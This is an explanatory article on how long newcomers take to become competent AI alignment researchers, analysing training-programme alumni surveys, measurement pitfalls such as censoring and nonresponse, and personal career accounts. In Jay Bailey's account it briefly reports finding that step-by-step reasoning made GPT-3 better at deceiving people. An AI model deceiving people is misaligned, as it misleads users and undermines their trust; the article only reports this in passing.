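# How Long It Takes to Become a Competent AI Alignment Researcher

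## What is being timed, and where the clock starts and stops

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. In *AI safety technical research*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours defines a misaligned system as one that will aim to do things people do not want it to do. Alignment is part of a larger field, AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers, among other things, evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, specifying a system's purpose and verifying that the finished system meets the specification. Organisations that train newcomers seldom separate alignment from the rest of technical AI safety, so most figures on training time cover both.

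Alignment research ranges from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. Some try to explain in human terms why a model behaves as it does (interpretability), while others look for ways to stop a model from causing harm even if it is unsafe (control). Both groups write a lot of code. Theoretical researchers define properties that a safe algorithm should have, then try to prove theorems about those properties or design algorithms that have them.

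Newcomers arrive by many routes, partly because these kinds of work need different skills and partly because the field is too young to have a standard degree. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers they could apply for some empirical jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning. It suggests that people who could get into a top machine-learning PhD aim to lead research, and that people with very strong mathematics aim for theory. Some newcomers have no research background, and as of 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on theory, was open to hiring them. 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* is an interview with a man who came to lead interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic.

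*Advice for Entering AI Safety Research*, a post aimed mainly at undergraduates, maps the field as a square with a cluster of topics and skills at each corner. Neighbouring corners, such as deep learning and conceptual work, have many links, while opposite corners have few. If the map is right, a year of study can help a lot with one kind of alignment research and only a little with another.

Four programmes represent the main kinds of training. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course in which small groups read set texts and discuss them with a facilitator. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an in-person bootcamp of four to five weeks that teaches machine learning engineering. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work part-time for a few months on a project under a research lead. MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program,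 connects fellows with mentors, experienced researchers who supervise their projects, for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. People often take more than one programme, and BlueDot lists both ARENA and MATS among those its alumni go on to.

### Starting marks

The earliest sensible point to start the clock is a person's first serious reading about alignment. Starting there leaves out the least learning time, but people have to date it from memory, and one will pick their first blog post while another picks their first technical paper.

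The first full-time month is easier to date because it usually follows the end of a job or a degree. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, a former engineer who had expected to need a few years reports getting a job three months after leaving software. The job was in policy, so the example doesn't apply directly to research, but it shows how much the starting point matters, because the three months exclude any reading done before the engineer quit.

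Entry to a programme has a recorded date, which is convenient for anyone who follows up alumni. But it comes late, after the programme has picked who gets to start. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a report from MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues write that the programme does better to select applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. Taken literally, this means that timing from the first day of MATS captures only the last tenth of the process. Timing from the first day of a BlueDot course captures something much closer to the whole, although both starting points count as "entry to a programme".

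None of these starting points accounts for earlier education. 80,000 Hours says a PhD takes four to six years, but someone who already has one is timed from the same point as someone who has just finished a first degree.

### Competence thresholds

The clock stops when a person reaches the competence threshold. A first publication is the easiest threshold to check because it is public and dated, but the work required varies a great deal. A workshop paper, which gets a lighter review at a side meeting of a conference, requires less than a paper at a main machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS, and a third author has usually done less than a first. 80,000 Hours advises that getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD program probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author conference paper. People on that route publish before they start their PhD, so stopping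 the clock at the first paper would count them as competent several years before most universities would.

A first research job means that an employer thinks the person useful enough to pay. Hiring also depends on which employers have room, and 80,000 Hours says a shortage of managers makes these jobs hard to get, so two equally skilled people could easily reach this threshold a year apart. Reports of job outcomes can also include people who only hope to be hired. ARENA's report on its May–June 2026 bootcamp lists eight participants who were applying for alignment roles and five who planned to, in addition to firmer outcomes.

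Independence, meaning the ability to do useful research without close supervision, is closer to what most people mean by competence. Studying alone on savings does not by itself make someone independent in this sense. Independence is also the hardest to put a date on. Hiring managers and research leads told MATS in late 2025 that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, so survey answers about independence deserve some caution.

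The most demanding threshold is leading others. 80,000 Hours distinguishes contributors, who mostly carry out research, from research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, though contributors sometimes become leads. At some large labs, the line between the two roles has blurred.

People do not always reach these milestones in the same order. An engineer may work on a safety team for years before being first author on a paper, while a doctoral student may write three papers before getting a job.

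### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

People need different skills to reach the same threshold. yams and colleagues sort safety workers into three types, based on interviews with people in the field. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each one to decide what to try next; their main example is Ethan Perez. A Connector develops the concepts that link experiments to theory and often originates research agendas, as Paul Christiano has. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes most by managing people and projects or by communicating. MATS describes its own research managers, who guide and support its fellows, as amplifiers.

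An Iterator's first publication can come early. yams and colleagues say that someone with proven technical ability can become "an arguably useful researcher relatively quickly" once they have a problem to solve and a community. Research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, takes longer. Iterators develop it by running many experiments while following the field's debates.

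Connectors take a long time to develop. They have to absorb a large literature and several rival ways of thinking, then test their own ideas in regular argument with other researchers, and they may publish little while they do. yams and colleagues warn that putting too much weight on a Connector's short-term output does that person's development a disservice. A survey that stops the clock at the first paper makes this mistake and will make Connectors look slow.

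An Amplifier may never need a first-author paper. Much of an Amplifier's training happens in ordinary management jobs outside the field, before any of the starting marks, so the measured time understates how long the training took.

Employers also look for different evidence from each type. An Iterator can show papers, code and a fast result on a timed programming test. Most interviewees trusted only extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks, to assess Connectors, so a Connector must first get to know the experts. The strongest sign of a promising Amplifier is often management experience. Amplifiers lead others early because their job is to manage, whereas some Iterators never lead a team.

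yams and colleagues offer the types as a rough handle and add that people's abilities converge with experience. In a comment on the later interviews, a member of the MATS side judged that the types still hold but that the emphasis is shifting, because labs expect AI to take over much of the Iterator's work within a few years. If so, the bar is rising while people train for it, and past durations will tend to understate future ones.

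### Research debt and distillation

Newcomers of every type spend much of their time understanding what others have already done. In *Research Debt* (2017), an essay about research in general, Chris Olah and Shan Carter call the avoidable part of that effort research debt. They use "interpretive labour" to mean the energy needed to get an idea from one person to another. An author can do more of this labour by explaining the idea well, or leave more of it to readers. Research debt is the interpretive labour that nobody has done, and it builds up as a field grows.

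A little algebra shows why it piles up. Suppose N researchers all want to follow one another's work. Each of them spends an amount of effort *a* on explaining, once, and an amount *b* on understanding each colleague, so the cost per person grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. In a small group the explaining dominates and rough notes will do. In a large one the second term takes over, and extra effort on explanation pays for itself many times. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. If one of them spent 20 more hours on a paper and thereby saved each of the others half an hour, the field would gain about 150 hours for those 20. (Not everyone reads every paper, so the real gain would be smaller. Newcomers who arrive later would add to it.)

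Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation. Undigested ideas are still rough because nobody has found the right analogy or way of thinking about them. Bad abstractions and notation persist because a field got stuck with its first attempt. Noise is the large number of papers with no easy way to filter them, and Olah and Carter think this is the main form of debt that experts experience.

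The remedy is distillation, which means taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. That definition comes from *Distillation and Pedagogy*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum that carries much alignment writing. Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did, so a field cannot leave distillation to people who do not understand the research.

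They also complain that researchers do not treat distillation as a real contribution. Someone who has spent a year writing explanations that spare others months of confusion may therefore not have reached either of the thresholds that are easiest to count, a publication or a research job.

### Elapsed time and focused hours

Elapsed time is calendar time from the start to the threshold, including part-time study, applications and waiting. Focused hours are the hours a person spends learning or doing research. For example, BlueDot's course takes 30 focused hours, which a participant can spread over six days at five hours a day or six weeks at five hours a week. The content is the same, but the second schedule takes seven times as much elapsed time.

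The gap widens with bigger tasks. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety recruiters, whose rough test for research engineers is whether they can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours is seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or 60 weeks at five hours a week, the pace of AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, which participants can take alongside a job. Elapsed weeks therefore roughly equal focused hours divided by hours per week, plus any weeks spent only waiting.

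An invented example puts the pieces together. Anneke is a software engineer, and none of her numbers come from data.

- In January 2022 she starts reading about alignment for 5 hours a week.
- In January 2023 she leaves her job and studies for 30 hours a week. A mentored programme turns her down, and from July she takes contract work and studies for 10.
- In January 2024 she enters the programme and works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, then 20 hours a week on a paper. A workshop accepts it at the start of July.
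- Over the summer she applies for jobs and studies for 10 hours a week. She starts as a research engineer in October 2024 and does about 35 focused hours a week.
- By January 2026 her manager has stopped checking her experimental plans.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time | Focused hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to programme | First publication | 6 months | 760 |
| First full-time month | Research job | 21 months | 1,930 |
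| First serious reading | First publication | 30 months | 2,060 |
| First serious reading | Independence | 48 months | 4,465 |

If a survey asked Anneke how long it took her, she could truthfully answer "six months" or "four years". The two middle rows differ by nine months of calendar time but only 130 focused hours. In the 21 months between leaving her job and finding a new one, she did about 48 full-time weeks, or 11 months, of study and research. The other ten months went to contract work, half-empty weeks and waiting for replies.

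## What surveys and follow-ups of programme alumni show

Most of the data on what becomes of newcomers comes from the programmes that train them, which usually ask alumni what they are currently doing. The results from BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, MATS and ARENA all give the share of alumni who had passed some threshold by some date. None includes the month in which a person first published, started a research job or stopped needing close supervision. Readers who know when the alumni started can use these shares to estimate something about how long it takes, though less than the percentages suggest.

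### Where alumni were when the programmes looked

BlueDot's follow-up covers more people than any other single programme's and starts near the beginning of the process. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, it accepted 342 people onto that year's course, and staff judged from the applications that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 BlueDot sent out a survey and also checked people's LinkedIn pages, websites and blogs for signs of safety work. It found 123 people, or 36% of the course, working roughly full-time on AI safety (BlueDot gives 37%). Excluding the original 18, the figure is 105 out of 324, or 32%, about two years after they applied.

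Some people take a reading course out of curiosity, and unless all 324 wanted to move into the field, these figures don't show that the median newcomer takes more than two years. Even among the 105 who did move, 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career when they applied. Looking people up has a big advantage over surveying them, since nobody drops out of the count by ignoring an email. But people with little online presence count as outside the field, so 32% may be a bit low.

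BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. The claim is too vague to use as a measurement because BlueDot does not define an impactful role on its website or state how many graduates it followed or how it did so. Its courses cover governance and biosecurity as well as technical safety.

MATS takes people who are much further along in becoming researchers. In early to mid 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of these, 49% described their current work as a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% as independent alignment research, a total of 78%. That figure combines people who had left MATS well under a year earlier with people who had left about two years earlier.

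"Independent" in that survey means working outside an organisation, which is not the same as passing the independence threshold. One respondent, who had tried living on short-term grants, had been "applying to any AI safety positions that work with my constraints for years". Somebody like that might have passed the publication threshold long ago but not yet the employment threshold. Although 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, this was a fairly low bar, since the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

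A smaller follow-up shows more clearly how much time had passed. After the ten-week main programme in early 2024, 36 scholars joined a four-month extension from April to July. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended, roughly eleven months after they had started the main programme. Eleven (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work and three had no paid position. Six were researching independently and four were doing PhDs. Almost all the scholars who described their plans at the end of the extension had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) and had done so. It attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions relative to interested researchers, so some of these scholars were employable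 within a year but had no paid position.

Two of the retrospective's results are unclear. The summary reports that 6% of scholars had joined technical safety organisations, but a later passage reports that about 17% had found work at established organisations. With 18 people, that is the difference between one person and three. The retrospective also gives 57% both as the share of published work that a conference accepted and as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. Since about 75% published something, the first reading would put the peer-reviewed share of the cohort at only 43%.

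AI Safety Camp takes newcomers earlier than MATS does. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found that only the camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors looked up 101 people from camps 4 to 6, which were all virtual, and found 21 who had no AI publication before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project and its direct follow-ups. Thirteen of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Including the 13 when timing newcomers from the camp to their first AI paper would have made newcomers look much quicker than they are.

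ARENA collects its outcome data by the last day of the course, which gets a 100% response rate but misses any jobs participants find later. ARENA surveyed all 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 bootcamp. Six had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, all offered before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them as a result of being at the bootcamp. At the end of the January–February 2026 course, four of 29 participants were in a hiring process and 24 were applying or planning to apply. More people had jobs at the end of the later course because it had admitted more people who already had offers.

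In the call for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 graduates work on AI safety or security, but did not explain how it got the figure. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found about the same share among 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. This is weak confirmation because a third of the profiles came from MATS, the nine include governance and journalism fellowships, and Clay says he judged by eye, without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

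Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more useful for judging how long training takes. Seventy-two of the 647 (11%) did another fellowship after the one he studied, and 80 (12%) had done one before. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, a fifth went on to another, compared with 7% at MATS. Nine people had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS. The camp can fairly report that someone who moves on to MATS is still in AI safety, but that person is also still in training. Their elapsed time spans both programmes, and neither programme's survey covers all of it.

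### Publications by cohort, and censoring

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 answered. The published breakdown covers 106 of them, names no author, and includes commentary that contradicts its tables. According to the commentary, alumni credited MATS less often with improving their skills than with giving them connections and a stronger CV. In the table, research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and connections with 24. The commentary also puts the share of alumni at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, while the table has at least 83% for every cohort. The analysis counted missing answers as "no".

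The table below shows the cohort data next to figures from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another unsigned analysis from the same series. Its figures come from a tracker of fellows' papers, as counted in 2026. A cohort number ending in .1 means the extension, and fellows who took part in more than one cohort appear only under their latest.

| Cohort | Answered in 2025 | Any publication | Top conference paper | AI safety organisation | Frontier lab | Published, by the 2026 tracker |
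|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% | 80% | – |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 67% | 83% | 50% | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 36% | 100% | 91% | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 80% | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 70% | 37 of 46 (80%) |
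| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 13% | 100% | 87% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 100% | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9.0 | – | – | – | – | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The two employment columns should not count as evidence about employment, because they cannot mean what their headings suggest. They add up to more than 100% in every cohort, so they must overlap. In cohort 8.1 they show more people at frontier labs than at AI safety organisations, so the lab group is not a subset of the other. It is also hard to believe that all 18 respondents from 8.1 were working at frontier labs when their extension had barely begun.

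Older cohorts have published more, as one would expect. Converted from percentages back into head counts, the results show that 34 of the 43 respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1 had published something (79%), as had 22 of 30 from the seventh programme (73%) and 12 of 33 from the eighth (36%). The seventh programme ran in the winter of 2024–25, so its fellows had had about half a year since the main phase, while the eighth had only just finished. Papers at top conferences took longer, with 47% of the respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1 having one, compared with 30% from the seventh programme and 18% from the eighth. Most people who answer these surveys seem to publish something within about a year of starting MATS, and many then seem to need another year or more for a top conference paper. The groups are small, though, and they differ in more than how long ago they took part.

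The low figures for recent cohorts are a case of censoring, because the eventual waiting times of fellows who have not yet published are unknown. According to the tracker analysis, which makes the same point, fellows from cohort 9.0 had had about six months to publish, while those from 6.0 had had about two years. Averaging the waiting times of only the 12 fellows from 9.0 who had published would understate the typical wait, because they were the fastest of 87.

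Fellows who did the extension published more often than those who stopped after the main programme, in all four cohorts where the tracker allows the comparison. The extra months probably helped, since scholars on the 2024 extension told MATS that ten weeks had been enough to build momentum but not to get publishable results. But MATS admitted 72% of applicants to the extension that spring, based on their mentors' endorsements, their funding and the quality of their research plans, and people with a good plan and an enthusiastic mentor would have published more often anyway.

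### People who do not answer

In 2024, 72 people answered MATS's alumni survey, or 46% of about 157 alumni. Of those 72, 56 were in alignment work. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the roughly 85 who did not answer were in alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

The same reasoning works for any survey. If *r* is the response rate, *p* the share among people who answered and *q* the share among people who did not, the overall share is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is the fraction of people who did not answer, and only more answers or information from other sources can narrow it.

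| Follow-up and result | Answered | Share among those who answered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 2024, in alignment work | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension, full-time on AI safety | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| MATS extension, no paid position | 18 of 36 | 17% | 8% | 58% |
| AI Safety Camp, camp was pivotal | 24 of 249 | 17% | 2% | 92% |

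AI Safety Camp's assessors surveyed alumni, and four of the 24 who replied believed that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The assessors calculated the lowest case from the survey but relied instead on publication records, which gave them 8%. That seems right, since nine in ten people did not reply to the survey.

The 85 MATS alumni who didn't answer the survey are unlikely to have all stayed in alignment, or to have all left it after a competitive research programme. If they were half as likely as the respondents to be in the field, the overall share was 57%. For the overall share to match the 80% that MATS gives for its pre-2025 graduates, 82% of the non-respondents would have had to be in the field, slightly more than among the respondents. That isn't impossible, because the 80% covers later cohorts and includes security work, but people who have left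 a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

The tracker offers a rough check on whether successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey. All ten respondents from cohorts 5.0 and 5.1 had published by 2025, but a year later the tracker had a publication for only 33 of the 51 fellows in those cohorts (65%). Part of this gap may arise because alumni can count a blog post as a publication, but it still looks as though successful people answered more often. For the sixth and seventh programmes, the survey and the tracker agree to within a few points. The 2025 survey also probably had a lower response rate than the 2024 one. MATS had trained more than 450 researchers by then, so if it wrote to all of them, at most 27% replied.

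The obvious remedy is to look alumni up. In a comment on the 2024 results, MATS staff said they had begun doing this to find out about employment, because that information is usually public.

### Who gets in, and what they would have done anyway

Even if every alumnus answered a survey, it would describe only the people the programme selected. ARENA had about 570 applications for some 30 places in 2026. MATS had about 2,200 for its summer programme that year and made about 120 offers. Successful applicants have often done much of the learning already, and MATS says it prefers such people.

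The MATS tracker analysis gives some direct evidence of how much fellows bring with them. It used only information from fellows' applications, such as coding-test scores, education and reviewers' ratings, to predict who would go on to publish. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the model ranked the publisher higher about three times in four, compared with one in two for guessing (the area under the curve was between 0.72 and 0.78). The real accuracy is lower, because the analyst tested the model on the same few dozen people used to fit it. For the two most recent cohorts, the applicant's existing publication record contributed most to the prediction. Some apparent quick first publications after MATS are therefore second or third publications by people who could already write papers.

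*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of the 17 programmes it audited had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and only two had published the response rate behind their outcome claims. Programmes that discuss what would have happened without them ask participants to imagine it. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents believed that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines two very different levels of confidence.

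The auditor also notes that, in that survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argues that people that motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway, so the programme may be reporting the effects of its selection as its own achievement. The argument has force, but someone willing to work for nothing may still lack a mentor, collaborators or a visa. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that if the people it selects had anywhere better to go, they would presumably go there, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a job at a safety organisation. That shows MATS was their best option that season, but not what they would have been doing a year or two later.

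Kidd added that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to change whether they get there. On that view, follow-ups should measure months saved. The 2024 survey included a question about this, which is the closest any of these follow-ups comes to measuring a duration. Of the alumni, 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These answers depend on alumni's estimates of how long publication would have taken without MATS. Some alumni also saw drawbacks to attending. One would probably have spent the time learning to code better, and another would have preferred to attend a year later, having since picked up machine-learning skills at ARENA.

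One inexpensive proposal for getting better evidence is to compare applicants who just made a programme's cut-off with those who just missed it. Eighteen months after the decision, the comparison would look at whether they work full-time on AI safety and whether they have published. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. The two groups are probably much alike, because small differences between applicants mean little. As evidence, the auditor cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, made once early on and again later. The average rating hardly moved, but individual ratings shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale (the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37). Most cohorts are too small to use this design on their own, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

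One commenter on the audit wanted MATS to randomise places among its best applicants. The reply was that only a few years may remain before artificial general intelligence, and a cohort with slightly weaker fellows is a real loss. Whether or not that forecast is right, the objection does not apply to the near-miss comparison, which uses decisions that programmes have already made. A stronger objection to the comparison is that a rejected applicant may join another programme the next month. The comparison would then measure one programme's advantage over its nearest rival, and both groups could have the same total training time.

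The auditor also asks whether the employer would have found someone equally good without the programme. That matters a great deal to a funder who wants the field to grow, but it has no bearing on how long one person takes to become competent.

### What it would take to measure a duration

The 78% figure from the 2024 survey of MATS alumni is compatible with median times to reach alignment work that differ by nearly a factor of two, depending on how many alumni were already doing such work when they started. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that all the alumni started exactly 18 months before the survey, that none later left the field, and that people reach alignment work at a constant monthly rate *k*, so the share who have got there after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*kt*). If none were doing alignment work when they started, a share of 78% at 18 months implies a *k* of about 0.084 and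 a median time of eight months. If half were already doing it, the other half must account for the remaining 28 points, so 56% of them had got there by 18 months and their median time is 15 months.

The error could also go the other way. Someone who took a research job after six months and quit after twelve would count as a "no" at 18 months, although they had passed the threshold quickly.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and the standard solution is time-to-event analysis. For each person, this method needs a start date, an end date, and a record of whether they had reached the threshold by then. The end date is when they reached the threshold or, if they hadn't, when they were last checked. In an invented example of ten alumni from several cohorts, five found a research job after 4, 6, 9, 14 and 20 months. The other five still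 had none when surveyed at 5, 10, 12, 13 and 24 months.

| Months since entry | Still looking and still under observation | Found a job | Estimated share still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90.0% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 78.8% |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 67.5% |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 45.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 22.5% |

Each month, the analyst multiplies the previous share by the fraction of people under observation who did not find a job. At 14 months, two of the three people still under observation did not find one, so the share falls from 67.5% to 45%. This is the first month below half, so the estimated median is 14 months. In symbols, this method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share still waiting as the product of 1 − *d*/*n* over all months in which anyone reaches the threshold, where *d* is the number who reach it that month and *n* is the number still under observation. A survey of the five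 who had jobs would have given a median of nine months, and an ordinary alumni report would have shown 50% of the group in research jobs, without giving a duration.

Alumni who were still looking for an alignment job when last contacted are counted up to that point and then left out of the calculation. This works only if they had the same prospects as the job-seekers who were still being followed. That assumption would fail if alumni who gave up also stopped answering emails, or if the hiring market got tougher for recent cohorts. People who take a permanent job in another field need their own category, because counting them as still looking implies that they will eventually find a job in alignment.

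For alignment researchers the record would need these dates:

- the first serious reading and the first full-time month, which only the person can supply;
- entry to every programme they attended, including other organisations' programmes;
- the first publication of any kind, the first workshop paper and the first main-conference paper, with the person's place in the author list;
- the start of the first paid research job;
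- the month in which a supervisor stopped checking their plans, and the month in which they first led a project, ideally with the supervisor's own answer alongside;
- the date on which they left the field, if they did, and the date of the last check if they have not yet reached a threshold.

To convert elapsed time into focused hours, the record would also have to include the person's rough weekly hours in each period and the months they spent mainly waiting for replies.

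Much of this data already exists in programmes' records, on published papers and on LinkedIn. MATS could probably estimate the median time from entry to a first paper, and perhaps to a first research job, without sending another survey. In his comments on the audit in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd mentioned that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. No programme has a record of when people first read seriously about alignment or when they became independent researchers, so somebody would have to ask newcomers early and follow up regularly.

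## What newcomers report about their own time

Personal accounts cover the months that alumni surveys leave out, because the writers usually say when they started, what they studied and what delayed them. Eleven accounts, published between 2020 and 2026, give enough detail to compare. Nine of the writers wanted to do technical research. The other two wanted to work on AI policy, but their searches for a first position were much like the others'.

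### Five months to a programme, another year to a job

Jay Bailey had been a software engineer for three and a half years when he decided to move into alignment. His computer science degree had included little mathematics, and his only machine-learning experience was half of an online course. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, gave him a grant to study for six months, roughly the fund's usual length for such grants. It paid 75% of what he had been earning as a contractor, plus a budget for tutors and computing. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes his first five months. At the end of that period, MATS invited him to Berkeley for two months of full-time research under Owain Evans.

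He had planned 25 hours of focused work a week and managed about 20, with some weeks at 15 and some at 30. Five months is about 21.7 weeks, so he worked roughly 430 focused hours. For part of that time he was already in an earlier phase of MATS, which paid its own stipend, so not all of those hours were private study. He estimated that he still owed the fund six to eight weeks of the six-month grant. That leaves 18 to 20 weeks, or 360 to 400 hours, of study on the grant.

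By his own assessment, he learned linear algebra and basic probability well and calculus poorly. He reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that train a system through rewards), worked through about three quarters of a machine-learning bootcamp's curriculum, and built a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, from scratch. In alignment, he finished an introductory course with a group, took a more advanced one through MATS, and read several long series of posts.

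Bailey had expected to need a full linear algebra course before touching PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, but came to think this was "very far from true". Early on, he showed his plan to AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps newcomers, and to people at labs where he hoped to work. Their comments led him to drop many such prerequisites. He learned the mathematics alongside the engineering instead, and the linear algebra became useful once he reached transformers. He also gave up a plan to go deeper into reinforcement learning when he saw that the field was moving to language models. He thinks he probably wouldn't have got into MATS without that change.

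He says that tutoring in mathematics, the ideas behind reinforcement learning and the bootcamp exercises sped up his learning quite a bit. He points out that a tutor costs little compared with the salary a grant has to replace. When a reader asked how he had become better at judging research agendas, he credited discussions with his course group and reading beyond the set texts. But he called this an intuition, since he couldn't know how he would have done without the group.

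In a sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey explains that MATS did not make him a competent researcher. He had a choice of two mentors. He turned down the one who worked on evaluations, which test what a model is capable of, because he doubted that governments or labs would act on the results. The other mentor, Evans, didn't have projects ready when Bailey arrived. While waiting, Bailey and another scholar found that letting GPT-3 reason step by step made it better at deceiving people. They wrote this up in a day or two, but Evans asked them not to publish it because he feared it would help others make models more capable. Bailey spent some of the remaining time on his mathematics, which he later judged a poor use of an engineer's time, and left feeling that he had done little.

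Bailey then moved into interpretability and applied to MATS again. The application included a two-week research sprint with a partner. The partner was so much quicker that they split up halfway through, and Bailey gave up a few days later. By then he had accepted six months' funding for an interpretability project. He struggled with that too, until he took over the engineering tasks that his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, kept putting off. Bailey reasoned that even if Bloom was better at both research and engineering, every task Bailey took on gave Bloom more time for research.

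Towards the end of 2023 he applied for jobs in evaluations, the area he had turned down at the start of the year, and the UK government's AI task force hired him nearly a year and a half after the grant began. MATS prefers applicants who are already 90% of the way to being a researcher. If he had been that far along after five months, he would have needed less than three weeks more. He needed about a year, and he spent much of it finding out which kind of research suited him. More study beforehand might not have shortened that search.

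### Four years without steady funding

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn describes giving up on alignment research in March 2020, after four years of trying. He had finished a computer science degree in 2014. From April 2016 he spent a year as a research student at Kagoshima University in Japan, where he experimented with interrupting reinforcement learning agents and spent much of his time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. For most of the next two years he worked part-time to support himself and wrote software that he hoped would persuade one of these organisations to hire him, but none did. Paul Christiano then paid for nine months of research between January 2019 and January 2020. When that money ran out, Möhn applied to two funds, one of them the Long Term Future Fund, and both turned him down.

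Möhn lists what stopped him in this order:

1. Funding comes first because it makes everything else possible. He had settled on 5,000 dollars a month as what he needed.
2. Results and relationships come next. His results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to go on paying, and he hadn't got to know anyone who could convince the funds of his potential.
3. He was short of time, and he wasted some of what he had until the beginning of 2020.
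4. He lived far from other alignment researchers and for family reasons didn't want to move.
5. He knew more than most young alignment researchers about writing software, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research.
6. Months of self-study did not close the gap between him and people with a master's degree or a PhD.

He mentions feedback and reading only towards the end. He knows whether the software he writes works, but research left him doubting whether he was doing anything useful. He also suspected that he wasn't suited to reading research articles.

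Several items on the list depend on one another. Money buys time to study, study leads to results, and results and contacts bring in money. Möhn thought that more funding would have broken all of these loops, and his experience partly supports this, since he had research funding for only nine of the 48 months.

Nicholas Kross was in the same loop but had not yet quit his job. *My AI alignment research agenda and threat model right now* names six constraints: three in mathematics (ability, concepts and notation), plus working memory, mental stamina and funding. Kross calls funding the only real bottleneck. In May 2023 he had a computer science degree and a full-time remote programming job, slept badly, and was too tired after work to write anything careful about alignment. Funders and employers want to see evidence of ability first. The usual evidence is published ideas, but Kross worried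 that good ideas about alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He hoped to be doing the research full-time within a year or two. Because he was not yet doing so, his timing is censored, like that of the MATS fellows who hadn't yet published.

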